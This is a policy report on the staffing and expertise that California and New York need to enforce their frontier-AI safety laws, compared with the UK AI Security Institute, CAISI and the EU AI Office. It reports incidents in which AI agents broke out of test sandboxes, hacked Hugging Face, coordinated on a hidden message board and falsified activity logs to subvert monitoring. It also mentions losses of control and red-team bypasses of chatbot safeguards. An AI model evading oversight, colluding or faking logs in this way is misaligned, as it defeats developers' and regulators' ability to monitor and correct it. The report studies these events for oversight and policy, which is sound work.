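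Cal OES can also issue regulations that recognize federal incident-reporting rules as equivalent to California's, but no public record shows that it has. DIGIT's short record is easier to explain, since the RAISE Act isn't in force yet. DIGIT has opened its registration portal, but no public record shows it questioning or penalizing a developer.

The California attorney general's office has been much more active. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, the office began investigating the company, issued subpoenas, and sued on November 16. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. The complaint, which is far more informative than anything Cal OES has published, also discloses that OpenAI admitted losing control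 of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

The office alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, which was far less than the office wanted. This is only the state's account, and *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) includes no response from OpenAI. If the account is accurate, even an office with subpoena power can spend months without getting the records an evaluator would need.

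It is unclear whether the case involves SB 53. Its caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than frontier AI. But the state can use the unfair competition law against violations of other laws, so SB 53 could still play a part. There is no public record of a penalty under SB 53.

Nine state lawyers, including the attorney general, are listed on the complaint. Technical staff wouldn't normally be listed there, so we can't tell from the complaint who will examine OpenAI's logs for the state. The state will need someone able to examine them, because it claims the attack was "entirely foreseeable" from the way OpenAI set up its tests. OpenAI can presumably find plenty of engineers to dispute that claim in testimony.

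States without a frontier AI law have asked questions too. In August, the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced that 15 states were demanding answers about the hack. A lawyer can write such a letter in a day, but if OpenAI replies with a technical account of its testing environment, at least one of the states will need someone who can evaluate it.

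### Did the break-ins reach Cal OES?

OpenAI apparently did not report the Hugging Face hack through SB 53's reporting system. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the August 10 hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities, but those authorities may not have included Cal OES.

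Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. None of these incidents triggered California's law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. An incident in May, in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website, did not trigger it either. Cal OES may have learned about all of them from the news.

It is harder to say whether Snow was right about Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the law's four types of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The only type that doesn't is deception of the developer to get around its controls or monitoring.

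Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that every condition for this type was debatable. Nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception, so the law's exemption for tests might not apply. (KQED treats the exemption as covering OpenAI's test, which seems too broad.) Arnold and Llerena thought the hardest condition to meet was "materially increased catastrophic risk," because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

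The evidence of deception got stronger in late August, when the research nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published the results of an investigation at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents had found a message board where they could communicate in secret, and about 700 had joined the attack. Agents had also faked parts of their activity logs, which looks very much like deceiving a developer to subvert its monitoring.

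Snow had testified more than two weeks earlier. No public record shows who at Cal OES decided that the incident fell below the threshold, what evidence they had, or whether they reconsidered after the investigators' report. Snow's conclusion could still be correct, since deception alone doesn't meet the threshold. But someone has to judge whether hundreds of agents cooperating to break out and falsify logs make a catastrophe materially more likely, and experienced evaluators could reasonably disagree with Cal OES.

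A report might not have helped much anyway. Arnold and Llerena note that the law requires it to include little more than the date and a brief summary. They say an official would also want to know other details, including how hard the testing environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, and how long OpenAI took to notice. A lawyer could send OpenAI these questions, but a security engineer would have to judge whether the environment was unusually weak or the agents were unusually capable, which call for different responses.

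In September, Newsom asked for advice on expanding the definition of a critical safety incident to include more losses of control. A broader definition would fix much of the reporting problem but worsen the staffing problem. If OpenAI had reported 80 losses of control and each took three days to examine, the work would take one employee 48 weeks, which is more than a working year. An office could instead spend an hour on each and investigate only the worrying ones, but it would want its most experienced person to do the sorting.

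### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 began about five weeks after the law took effect. After OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of ignoring its own safety rules. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the disagreement in detail.

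OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to classify its models' dangerous abilities. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model the company treated as "high" risk in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that this classification required safeguards against the model deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

OpenAI replied that a model needed those safeguards only if it combined high cyber risk with "long-range autonomy," the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI conceded the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model.

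A lawyer can assess whether the wording is ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and didn't find them ambiguous. A lawyer can also assess whether a company may clarify a commitment on the day it releases the model the commitment covers. If the lawyer sides with the Midas Project on both points, the state may only need to establish that the safeguards were missing.

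If OpenAI's reading is right, however, the case depends on whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure this. It relied on substitute tests, and its internal experts confirmed the result. The Midas Project responded that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already ranked first on benchmarks of autonomous work.

Neither argument is conclusive. A model can beat all its competitors and still be unable to work alone for long, and a substitute test made up of short tasks could fail to show that a model can work well for a whole day. An evaluator would want to see the tests, and to know what score would have changed OpenAI's conclusion and whether the model had as much time and as many tools as a customer could give it.

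According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the high threshold in cybersecurity, but applied the classification because it couldn't rule that out. OpenAI also lacked a definitive measure of autonomy, yet it concluded that the safeguards were unnecessary. This could be reasonable if the model did very badly on the autonomy tests, but if it came close to passing them, OpenAI was much less cautious about autonomy than about cybersecurity.

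OpenAI's own staff supplied nearly all the technical judgment on the public record, while the criticism came from an advocacy group and a watchdog. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. It may have hired a good consultant and looked into the complaint thoroughly, but ten months later there is no public finding.

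The Hugging Face attack revived the dispute, as Fortune (2026) reported in July, because the safeguards in question are meant to catch models that work against their developers' intentions. But the attack is only weak evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex, because it involved later models in an internal test with safeguards off.

In September, the Midas Project made a simpler complaint. OpenAI had published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May, with risk tiers for cyber offense, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and had committed to assigning each new model a tier from one to three in every category. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the system cards for OpenAI's next three major releases, ending with GPT-6 Astra, contained no tiers.

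OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under the older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. But according to the Midas Project, that framework includes no assessment of loss of control, the danger that the summer's break-ins had made most pressing.

On the public evidence, this complaint looks stronger than the one from February, and investigating it takes almost no technical knowledge. Anyone can search three system cards for the tiers. A lawyer could then ask OpenAI whether it assigned them privately or not at all. The state would need an evaluator only if OpenAI produced the missing assessments and the state doubted their conclusions. The existing offices could therefore handle some framework disputes, even if they can't yet handle one like February's.

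### Ways to borrow expertise

States can use the knowledge of people they don't employ. California has relied on outside experts throughout its work on frontier AI, and both California and New York have other options.

| Source of expertise | Who pays | Who chooses | Staff the state still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic working group | Probably members' own institutions, for most of their time | Governor | People to turn advice into law |
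| Advisers on the executive order | No fee announced | Governor | People to write the rules and carry them out |
| Independent verification organizations | Probably the developers they review | Probably the developers, from a state-certified list | Experts to set criteria and check reviews |
| Staff shared between states | Each state, or a joint fund | The states involved | At least one evaluator in the group |
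| Technologists in attorneys general's offices | State budget | Attorney general | Specialists for particular dangers |
| AI tools | State budget | The office using them | Someone who can check the output |

The working group that Newsom convened in 2024 is the most influential example so far. Its report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), drew on empirical research, historical analysis and simulations. Three months later, SB 53 followed many of the report's ideas. The work suited researchers because it involved general principles and had an end date, whereas reading filings every quarter would appeal to professors much less.

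The state didn't accept everything the group recommended. According to the California State Assembly analysis, legislators first turned its advice on third-party assessment into a requirement for annual audits, delayed so that the "nascent industry" of AI auditors could grow. They later dropped the audits. It isn't clear whether anyone had a technical reason for this or whether legislators did it only to get the bill signed.

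Newsom used a smaller group in 2026. On September 18, he signed Executive Order N-9-26, which gave the state's Government Operations Agency until November 16 to recommend changes to AI safety law. Five days later, he named four advisers (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026): Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who studies AI alignment and regulation; Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who once advised the US AI Safety Institute.

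The four are a strong group for designing a regulatory system, and no state pay scale could have attracted them all. They had 54 days and were supposed to consult technical researchers, but nothing in the governor's descriptions suggests that any of the four has run model evaluations. They could help California decide who should check a developer's tests, but the state would still have to find someone to do it.

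State offices can also get outside help without asking for it. In November, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53. It covers practical questions such as how detailed safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident information. Cal OES could use it almost as a free training manual, and DIGIT could use most of it too.

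The guide's list of contributors shows how small this field is. Michael Chen, one of the guide's 13 authors, has since joined Cal OES. Another author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the 2025 working group, is now at Anthropic. Dean Ball, a member of the guide's advisory group, has joined OpenAI. All three finished their work on the guide before moving, so the moves don't show that the guide favors anyone. But officials who rely on outside advisers have reason to remember that some of them may want to work for a lab later.

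Chen's move helps the state because Cal OES now has at least one person who has thought carefully about how to implement the law, whatever his job there. It also shows that borrowing outside experts can lead to hiring them.

### Sharing staff and using AI

In 2025, California's privacy agency and the attorneys general of several other states formed the Consortium of Privacy Regulators to share expertise and coordinate investigations, though each state still employs its own people. Sharing expertise works well in privacy because several members have experienced staff, so an office that is weak in one area can ask another for help.

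Frontier AI offices don't have that advantage yet. Regular meetings between California and New York won't give either state a good evaluator if neither employs one. Sharing becomes much more valuable once one state has hired an evaluator, provided the other can legally show that person its filings. Developers' disclosures about internal use are probably the most valuable information the states will get, and Arnold and Llerena criticize some states' restrictions on sharing them.

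States can more easily use technologists in attorneys general's offices, since they already work for the state. In 2021, New York's attorney general reported that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments sent to a federal agency about internet regulation were fake, a finding that took serious data analysis. The office's new ASSET unit could build on that experience. But finding duplicate comments is very different from deciding whether a model deliberately underperformed on a test, so these teams would still have to hire or retrain someone for evaluations.

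AI can reduce the amount of reading. No public record shows Cal OES or DIGIT using it on safety filings, but California has tried generative AI for other purposes. The California State Assembly (2026) recorded that a Government Operations Agency report on those trials arrived in May.

An official could give an AI tool every commitment in a developer's framework and have it look for each one in the next system card. In the case of the September complaint against OpenAI, this check would very likely have found that the risk tiers were missing. The documents are public, so there would be no confidentiality problem.

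Suppose the tool checks 40 commitments for each of 20 releases, and developers have broken 10 of the 800. If it catches 90% of the broken ones and wrongly flags 5% of the others, it will flag nine real problems and raise about 40 false alarms. A lawyer who took two hours on each could check all 49 in about two and a half weeks, which would be an excellent use of the lawyer's time.

Reviewing the February dispute would be harder to automate. An AI tool could probably list good questions about OpenAI's autonomy tests, but it couldn't get the unpublished results, and an official with no experience of evaluations would struggle to notice if the tool's assessment of them was wrong. Developers will also use AI to write their filings, and could run the same kind of tool before submitting them and rewrite whatever it flags. That would make filings more complete without necessarily making models safer.

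### Can verification organizations replace state experts?

California's most ambitious plan is to have private organizations review AI developers. The state's executive order gives the Government Operations Agency until May 1, 2027 to publish the criteria for certifying these organizations. The agency must also do the groundwork for the registry of AI auditors by December 1, 2027. Developers will therefore have no certified organization to review them for at least the first 16 months of SB 53.

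This approach has a big advantage for a state with a rigid pay scale, because a verification organization can pay an evaluator $400,000, pass the cost on to developers and hire within weeks. It could also keep a virologist, a security engineer and a statistician busy across several clients, whereas Cal OES might need each for only a month a year.

Accreditation also takes fewer experts than direct review. On the earlier assumptions, an evaluator would need 64 weeks to read 20 model releases and 24 internal-use summaries. If California instead certified five organizations, spent three weeks assessing each, and repeated two of their 20 release reviews to see whether it reached the same conclusions, the work would take 19 weeks. If developers doubled their releases to 40, direct review would take 104 weeks, while accreditation would take 23 if the state still repeated a tenth of the reviews.

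Borrowing outside experts can therefore cut the state's need for evaluators by more than two-thirds, but not to zero. The state still needs someone with technical knowledge to judge whether an applicant knows how to elicit a model's abilities, because a lawyer would have to rely on CVs and references. Someone also has to do the repeat reviews, which are the state's main protection against sloppy work. Even then, if four of the 20 reviews were bad, repeating two at random would have only a 37% chance of including at least one of them.

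The people doing the 19 weeks of work would need to be at least as skilled as those doing the 64, because they would be telling specialists that their conclusions were wrong, perhaps in front of a judge. An office might reasonably hire one very experienced evaluator for this instead of three ordinary ones, which makes the limits on senior technical pay more of a problem.

Keeping reviewers independent is also difficult. If developers can choose from five certified organizations, they have a reason to avoid the strictest, and all five organizations will know this. The state could assign reviewers itself or pay them from a common fund. Either would help, but a reviewer might still hope to be hired by the lab.

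Even capable, fair-minded investigators are limited by the access they get. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine only the period from June 26 to July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report was still far more useful than anything Cal OES is known to have received, but it couldn't answer some of the questions a regulator would care about most, because OpenAI had set the terms.

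A state could set better terms for outside reviews by law, but it would need to know what to ask for, such as logs from May, a version of the model without safeguards, and interviews with the engineers who saw the early warnings. A technical employee who spent a few weeks writing those terms could make every later review more useful.

The recommendations published on November 18 would make the state's judgment more important. The Governor of California proposes that the state set baseline safety standards, instead of letting each company write its own, and that independent reviewers test models throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also limit AI systems that design their own successors. These changes would need legislation, and somebody would have to write and update the standards. Verification organizations could help, but they would be helping to draft the rules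 that determine how much work they get.

Under the same proposals, the state could order a developer to shut down a model in an emergency. An official might have an hour to decide whether the developer's explanation was credible, and a wrong decision could cut off millions of customers or leave a dangerous model running. The reviewer embedded at the lab might be the best-informed person available, but might also have approved the model the week before. The state would need about five evaluators of its own to keep one on duty at all times, or perhaps two or three with an on-call rota.

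## Comparison with the UK AI Security Institute and US federal technical bodies

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has more than 100 technical staff, and the top salary in its job notices is £145,000, or about $195,000. New York offered up to $213,995 for DIGIT's deputy director, and CCST offered up to $220,000 for one adviser at Cal OES. So a government can recruit a large team of model evaluators without matching the labs' pay, or even paying more than US states. But UK AISI is a national research institute with generous funding, early access to unreleased models and no power to impose penalties, so only some of what it does would work in a small state office that enforces a law.

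### How the UK built its team

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the UK AI Security Institute in November 2023. It puts its funding at £66 million a year, about $89 million. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article republished by Malaysia's The Star, puts the government's backing at £360 million, presumably over several years. In October, HM Treasury announced another £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), but didn't specify a period. If ministers spread it over three years, annual funding would rise by about 60%.

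Technical salaries are a fairly small part of the £66 million. If 100 technical staff cost an average of £145,000 each, including pensions and payroll taxes, they would account for £14.5 million, or 22%. The rest presumably goes on policy and operations staff, computing, test networks and grants to outside researchers.

Britain's civil service also has pay scales, but the AI Security Institute adds an allowance to pay above them. *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, an August 2026 job notice from the institute, lists five pay levels starting at £65,000. At the top level, a "technical allowance" of £70,395 nearly doubles the base salary of £74,605. The notice also places the job outside the government's usual pay framework for digital and data specialists. The job involves managing research programs and doesn't require a machine-learning researcher, so the institute doesn't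 reserve the allowance for engineers.

The allowance also saves the government money on pensions. The employer contributes 28.97% of base pay, or about £21,600 a year at the top level. It would contribute about £42,000 if the rate applied to the whole salary.

Dana, the hypothetical evaluator who fell a year short of California's IT experience requirement, would find it much easier to apply in London. According to its careers page, the AI Security Institute asks technical applicants for a CV and a short statement, then gives them one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews. The published process doesn't involve counting course credits or ranking candidates on an eligible list. The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsors visas, while nontechnical staff must meet the usual civil service nationality rules. Security vetting could still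 rule Dana out of some jobs. The August notice, for example, requires a clearance that normally depends on five years of UK residence.

The UK AI Security Institute's staff come from AI companies, universities and British intelligence agencies. Jade Leung, until recently its chief technology officer, had led OpenAI's governance team. Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield, who were chief scientist and research director in mid-2026, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. There seems to be no published count of employees from frontier labs, but The Star reports that many employees turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages for what some called a government "tour of duty."

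Staff on tours of duty eventually leave, and the institute's leadership has changed a lot in 2026. By November, its careers page listed Irving as a former chief scientist. Leung left her full-time roles at the end of September for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Adam Beaumont was interim director in May, and Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell are now the institute's two directors. The institute still published one of its most important tests two months after Leung stepped back, whereas a state office with one evaluator would have had to stop testing when that person left.

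The UK has also had to deal with officials who own lab shares or later take jobs at labs. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute, before its value rose enormously. In a September letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the House of Commons science committee objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while planning to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency. Selling shares outright, as Hogarth did, is a cleaner solution, but few engineers would choose to do that for a two-year job.

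### The UK's pay gap is about as large as California's

The middle of the institute's five pay levels runs from £105,000 to £115,000, or about $148,000 at the midpoint. Anthropic's average visa salary of $264,000 is 1.8 times that midpoint and 2.0 times the pay of the California attorney general's technical adviser.

The comparison is similar for total compensation. Adding the pension contribution brings the UK midpoint to about $172,000. Anthropic's average package of $1.28 million is 7.4 times that amount and 6.4 times the technical adviser's total compensation. These ratios are approximate, because exchange rates change and American benefits include health insurance that British employees mostly don't need from an employer. Still, given these ratios, it is hard to argue that California's pay gap alone prevents the state from hiring evaluators.

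British technology salaries are generally lower than American ones, so a £110,000 salary at UK AISI is probably higher than the pay for most AI jobs in London outside the frontier labs. The starting salary for California's technical adviser is well below the US median for AI jobs at a similar level of experience. A candidate with no lab offer would therefore often take a pay cut to work for California, but might get a raise at UK AISI.

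### CAISI

The closest US equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST recently renamed it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but the older name is still more familiar. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and runs unclassified tests for national security risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons.

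CAISI has far less money than UK AISI. The Star reports that its 2026 funding is about $10 million, while the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, gives an operating budget of $15 million and argues that this is too little for the work the government has assigned it. The two figures may cover different years or different costs. Either way, DIGIT, a single state office, has about as much money ($10.4 million) as the federal government spends on its main AI testing body.

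There seems to be no current public count of CAISI's technical staff. At UK AISI's ratio of about 100 technical staff to $89 million, $10 million to $15 million would support 11 to 17 people. CAISI might have more if it spends less on computing and can draw on other NIST scientists.

Federal pay rules are looser than California's but still restrictive. Most federal salaries can't exceed $197,200 in 2026, a limit tied to the pay of senior political appointees. NIST has its own pay bands, but the same limit applies to most of its staff. An agency can ask the Office of Personnel Management for permission to pay up to about $250,000 for a critical job. That would be enough to match many labs' base salaries, though not their stock.

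Since late 2023, the Office of Personnel Management has also let federal agencies hire directly for several kinds of AI jobs, which means a manager can appoint a qualified applicant without rating and ranking everyone who applied. Dana could be fourth on a California list, too low to be hired, but a federal manager with this authority could appoint her.

CAISI can also borrow people. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists federal employment and guest researcher arrangements among the options. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, state governments and some nonprofits for up to two years, extendable to four. A borrowed professor can stay on the university's payroll while the agency reimburses the cost, so the federal salary limit matters much less. Agencies can't use this law to borrow company employees.

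The center was still vulnerable to politics. In February 2025, the Trump administration began dismissing probationary employees, who are mostly people in their first year or two in a job. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, was about a year old, so most of its direct hires were exposed. News reports said NIST might lose about 500 people, but it dismissed far fewer that spring, and it is unclear how many of them worked on AI. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, also left in February and later joined Anthropic. California and New York could have tried to recruit anxious federal evaluators, but neither had passed its frontier AI law yet.

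Members of Congress from both parties now want to give CAISI more money. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told lawmakers it would benefit from more resources. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year. According to FedScoop, he proposed that amount in an amendment but withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment.

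StateScoop reports that a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorize $100 million a year. That is slightly more than UK AISI's £66 million and would fund about 112 technical staff at UK AISI's ratio of technical staff to budget. But Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately each year, and the bill was still a discussion draft in November.

### The EU AI Office

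Neither UK AISI nor CAISI can fine a developer. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, employs technical staff and also enforces the EU AI Act. It can demand documents, require access to a model to evaluate it, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission put the office's staff at more than 125 in 2025, including lawyers, policy specialists and administrators.

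*Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the EU's rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any US state law. The EU office therefore needs more people than a state would for the same depth of review. The office is a useful precedent for legal powers, but its headcount is a poor target for California or New York.

| Body | Annual money | Technical staff | Top advertised pay | Access to unreleased models | Legal powers over developers |
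|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £66 million ($89 million) | More than 100 | £145,000 ($195,000), excluding senior leaders | Yes, voluntary | None |
| CAISI | $10–15 million | Perhaps 11–17 (estimate from funding) | $197,200 (usual federal limit) | Yes, voluntary | None |
| EU AI Office | Part of the Commission's budget | More than 125 staff of all kinds in 2025 | EU staff pay scales | Can require it for an evaluation | Fines up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million |
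| California | About $3.2 million for SB 53 | A few jobs advertised | $153,000 as a state employee, $220,000 through CCST | No right to it | Attorney general can seek $1 million per violation |
| New York | $10.4 million for DIGIT | None announced | $213,995 (deputy director) | No right to it | Attorney general can seek $1 million, then $3 million; small daily fines by DIGIT |

At the UK's ratio of staff to funding, DIGIT could support about 12 technical people and California three or four, though DIGIT also has other work to pay for. Even four good evaluators would be more than enough to do the 64 weeks of reading in the earlier example.

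### What the UK's staff can produce

On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of whether OpenAI's models could break into a simulated company network without human help. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the network, Zero Energy, as its hardest so far. AISI developed its recent networks in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency. The accompanying paper, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), says the design had been through a security review and that nobody had deliberately planted a way in.

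GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs, so its true success rate could be anywhere from about 74% to 100%, using the same statistics as in the Larkspur example. The sample is small, but more runs could hardly have changed the conclusion that the model can do the task.

The test conditions favored the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the models' cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The results therefore don't show that a customer using the public version could break into a well-defended company, but they are a large change from April, when the best model had only just beaten the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network.

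Other parts of government could use the result right away. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity agency responded by urging organizations to reassess their resilience. The institute concluded that its findings supported OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber risk. A state office has to decide whether to believe such ratings, and in this case a government team had checked one with its own test.

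GPT-6.2 Astra's median computing cost was $168 a run, so 12 runs cost roughly $2,000. A state could afford that, but it would struggle to afford staff who can design a realistic network, keep an AI agent inside it and recognize when a setup error has affected the result.

Some useful tests will cost more. In July, the institute warned that small computing budgets can make models look less dangerous than they are, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). This matters most when a model fails. GPT-6.2 Astra's successes would count at any budget, but if a state spent $50 a run on another model and it failed 12 times, the state wouldn't know whether the model lacked the skill or the budget was too small.

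Tests can also go wrong in ways that a small office would struggle to handle. In July 2026, during a UK AISI cyber test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute found no resulting harm. Since this happened to experienced testers with a large budget, a state should be very cautious about letting two or three people run similar tests.

### Tests without penalties, and penalties without tests

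Comparing the states with UK AISI on headcount would be unfair because they do different jobs. UK AISI tests what models can do and advises the government, but it can't make a developer publish a safety framework, report an incident or correct a false statement. The Star reports that the institute doesn't receive information about how developers train their top models. California and New York have some of those powers but don't run tests.

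British ministers have so far resisted giving the institute legal powers. When an MP asked about this in July 2025, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). The Hugging Face attack has put pressure on that position. In her September letter, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked whether AI companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

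The lack of penalties may help the institute get access. A developer that gives UK AISI an unreleased model risks an embarrassing report and some extra work on safeguards. If it gave the same model to California's attorney general, it could be handing over evidence for a lawsuit. OpenAI's lawyers would probably advise against that, especially now that the state is suing the company.

A state that wants access may therefore have to require it by law, as the EU does, or keep the testers separate from the lawyers. New York's research center at Binghamton could help because developers might trust a university more than an enforcement office. But they would probably want a promise that the results won't go to the attorney general, and New York would have to decide whether private advice is worth giving up that evidence.

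States could also enforce their laws using tests run by others. Suppose OpenAI had called GPT-6.2 Astra low-risk in its transparency report. UK AISI's result, which neither state would have paid for, would have given California or New York a strong reason to investigate. The state would still have needed one evaluator to judge whether the head start and missing defenders explained the difference.

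Published tests will help with only some claims, though. UK AISI keeps much of its research private and chooses topics that matter to the British government. Its network test couldn't have settled February's dispute over whether GPT-5.3-Codex could work independently for long periods, and a state can't use it to determine whether a developer followed its own framework.

### Which UK advantages could a state copy?

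Pay is the easiest difference for the states to address. New York's deputy director range already exceeds the UK's top advertised salary. In California, an allowance of 24% of base pay would lift the technical adviser from the top of the current range to the bottom of CCST's. The allowance at the top of UK AISI's scale is 94%. California already pays differentials for some hard-to-fill jobs, so there is precedent for an allowance.

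Skills tests would be easy to copy too. UK AISI's published process shows that a public employer can select people competitively without giving much weight to years of IT experience. The visa policy would be harder to copy because states have to work within federal immigration law, but sponsoring a few evaluators would at least widen the pool beyond Americans.

Many UK AISI staff gave up a lot of money to work there, so the work must offer something the labs don't. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads the institute's team for attacking models' safeguards, chose it over a technology job in San Francisco after Harvard. His team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, then shared the results so the company could fix the problem. Someone like Davies would enjoy reading a risk summary and writing a memo about it much less.

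A state can appeal to people who want their findings to have legal consequences. A UK AISI evaluator who finds a serious flaw must rely on the developer to fix it, while one working for California's attorney general might help win a court order. The states could also let evaluators publish research, as UK AISI does, and give them a day a week to work with a university. The university day would take up about nine of each person's 44 working weeks, but it could attract candidates who worry about falling behind in their field.

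No state agency is likely to match the computing resources of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing infrastructure. But a state needs only a tiny fraction of that to check filings, and UK AISI releases many of its testing tools for free, including a software package called Inspect. An evaluator who knows Inspect could rerun simple tests on a public model without building everything from scratch.

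Access to unreleased models will be the hardest advantage to reproduce. Even UK AISI built its team before it had dependable access. In May 2024, MPs praised the institute's recruitment but expressed "major concern" that it couldn't get developers' future models, Research Professional News reported. By September 2026, the institute was testing GPT-6 Astra before release, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

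That sequence is mildly encouraging for a state that hires good people now, but voluntary access can disappear. CSIS notes that a US export control order in June 2026 blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The government lifted the order within weeks, but while it lasted, it could have cut off UK AISI's mostly non-American staff and any foreign evaluator a state had hired.

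States don't necessarily need to hold the models themselves. CSIS reports that Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to use third-party evaluators, a duty that California and New York dropped from their bills. If the requirement works, Illinois could get test results from evaluators with proper access.

Three prime ministers from two parties have strongly backed the institute. Sunak created it, Keir Starmer made its chief technology officer his AI adviser, and Andy Burnham's government has announced the extra £120 million. The directors can also reach the prime minister personally, as de Zoete and Burnikell did in November with *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Governors can provide this kind of support, and Newsom and Hochul have both endorsed frontier AI policy. But Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and Cal OES's two positions have not yet been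 through a change of governor.

### Could states rely on CAISI?

If CAISI published thorough tests of every major American model, California and New York could concentrate on comparing the results with developers' filings. CAISI has the access to do this. CSIS reports that CAISI has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, which cover most of the companies whose filings matter to the states.

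CAISI's limited publication makes its work less useful to state agencies. In June 2026, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to have CAISI resume publishing its evaluations of frontier models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Most of the model evaluations that NIST lists from 2026 cover Chinese systems, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Those evaluations won't help a state official decide whether to believe Anthropic's latest transparency report.

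CAISI might share unpublished results with states privately, but developers provide access voluntarily and could object. The federal government has little reason to share the results over their objections, since NIST describes CAISI as industry's main point of contact for testing within the government, and the Trump administration has created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. If California relied on CAISI to help enforce its AI law, it would depend on an administration that may be trying to overturn that law.

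The $100 million proposal has the same problem. According to StateScoop, a coalition of state lawmakers has urged Congress to reject the Great American AI Act because it would override state AI laws. If the Act passed in that form, CAISI might finally have enough staff to produce the evidence states need, but the states would no longer have the power to act on it.

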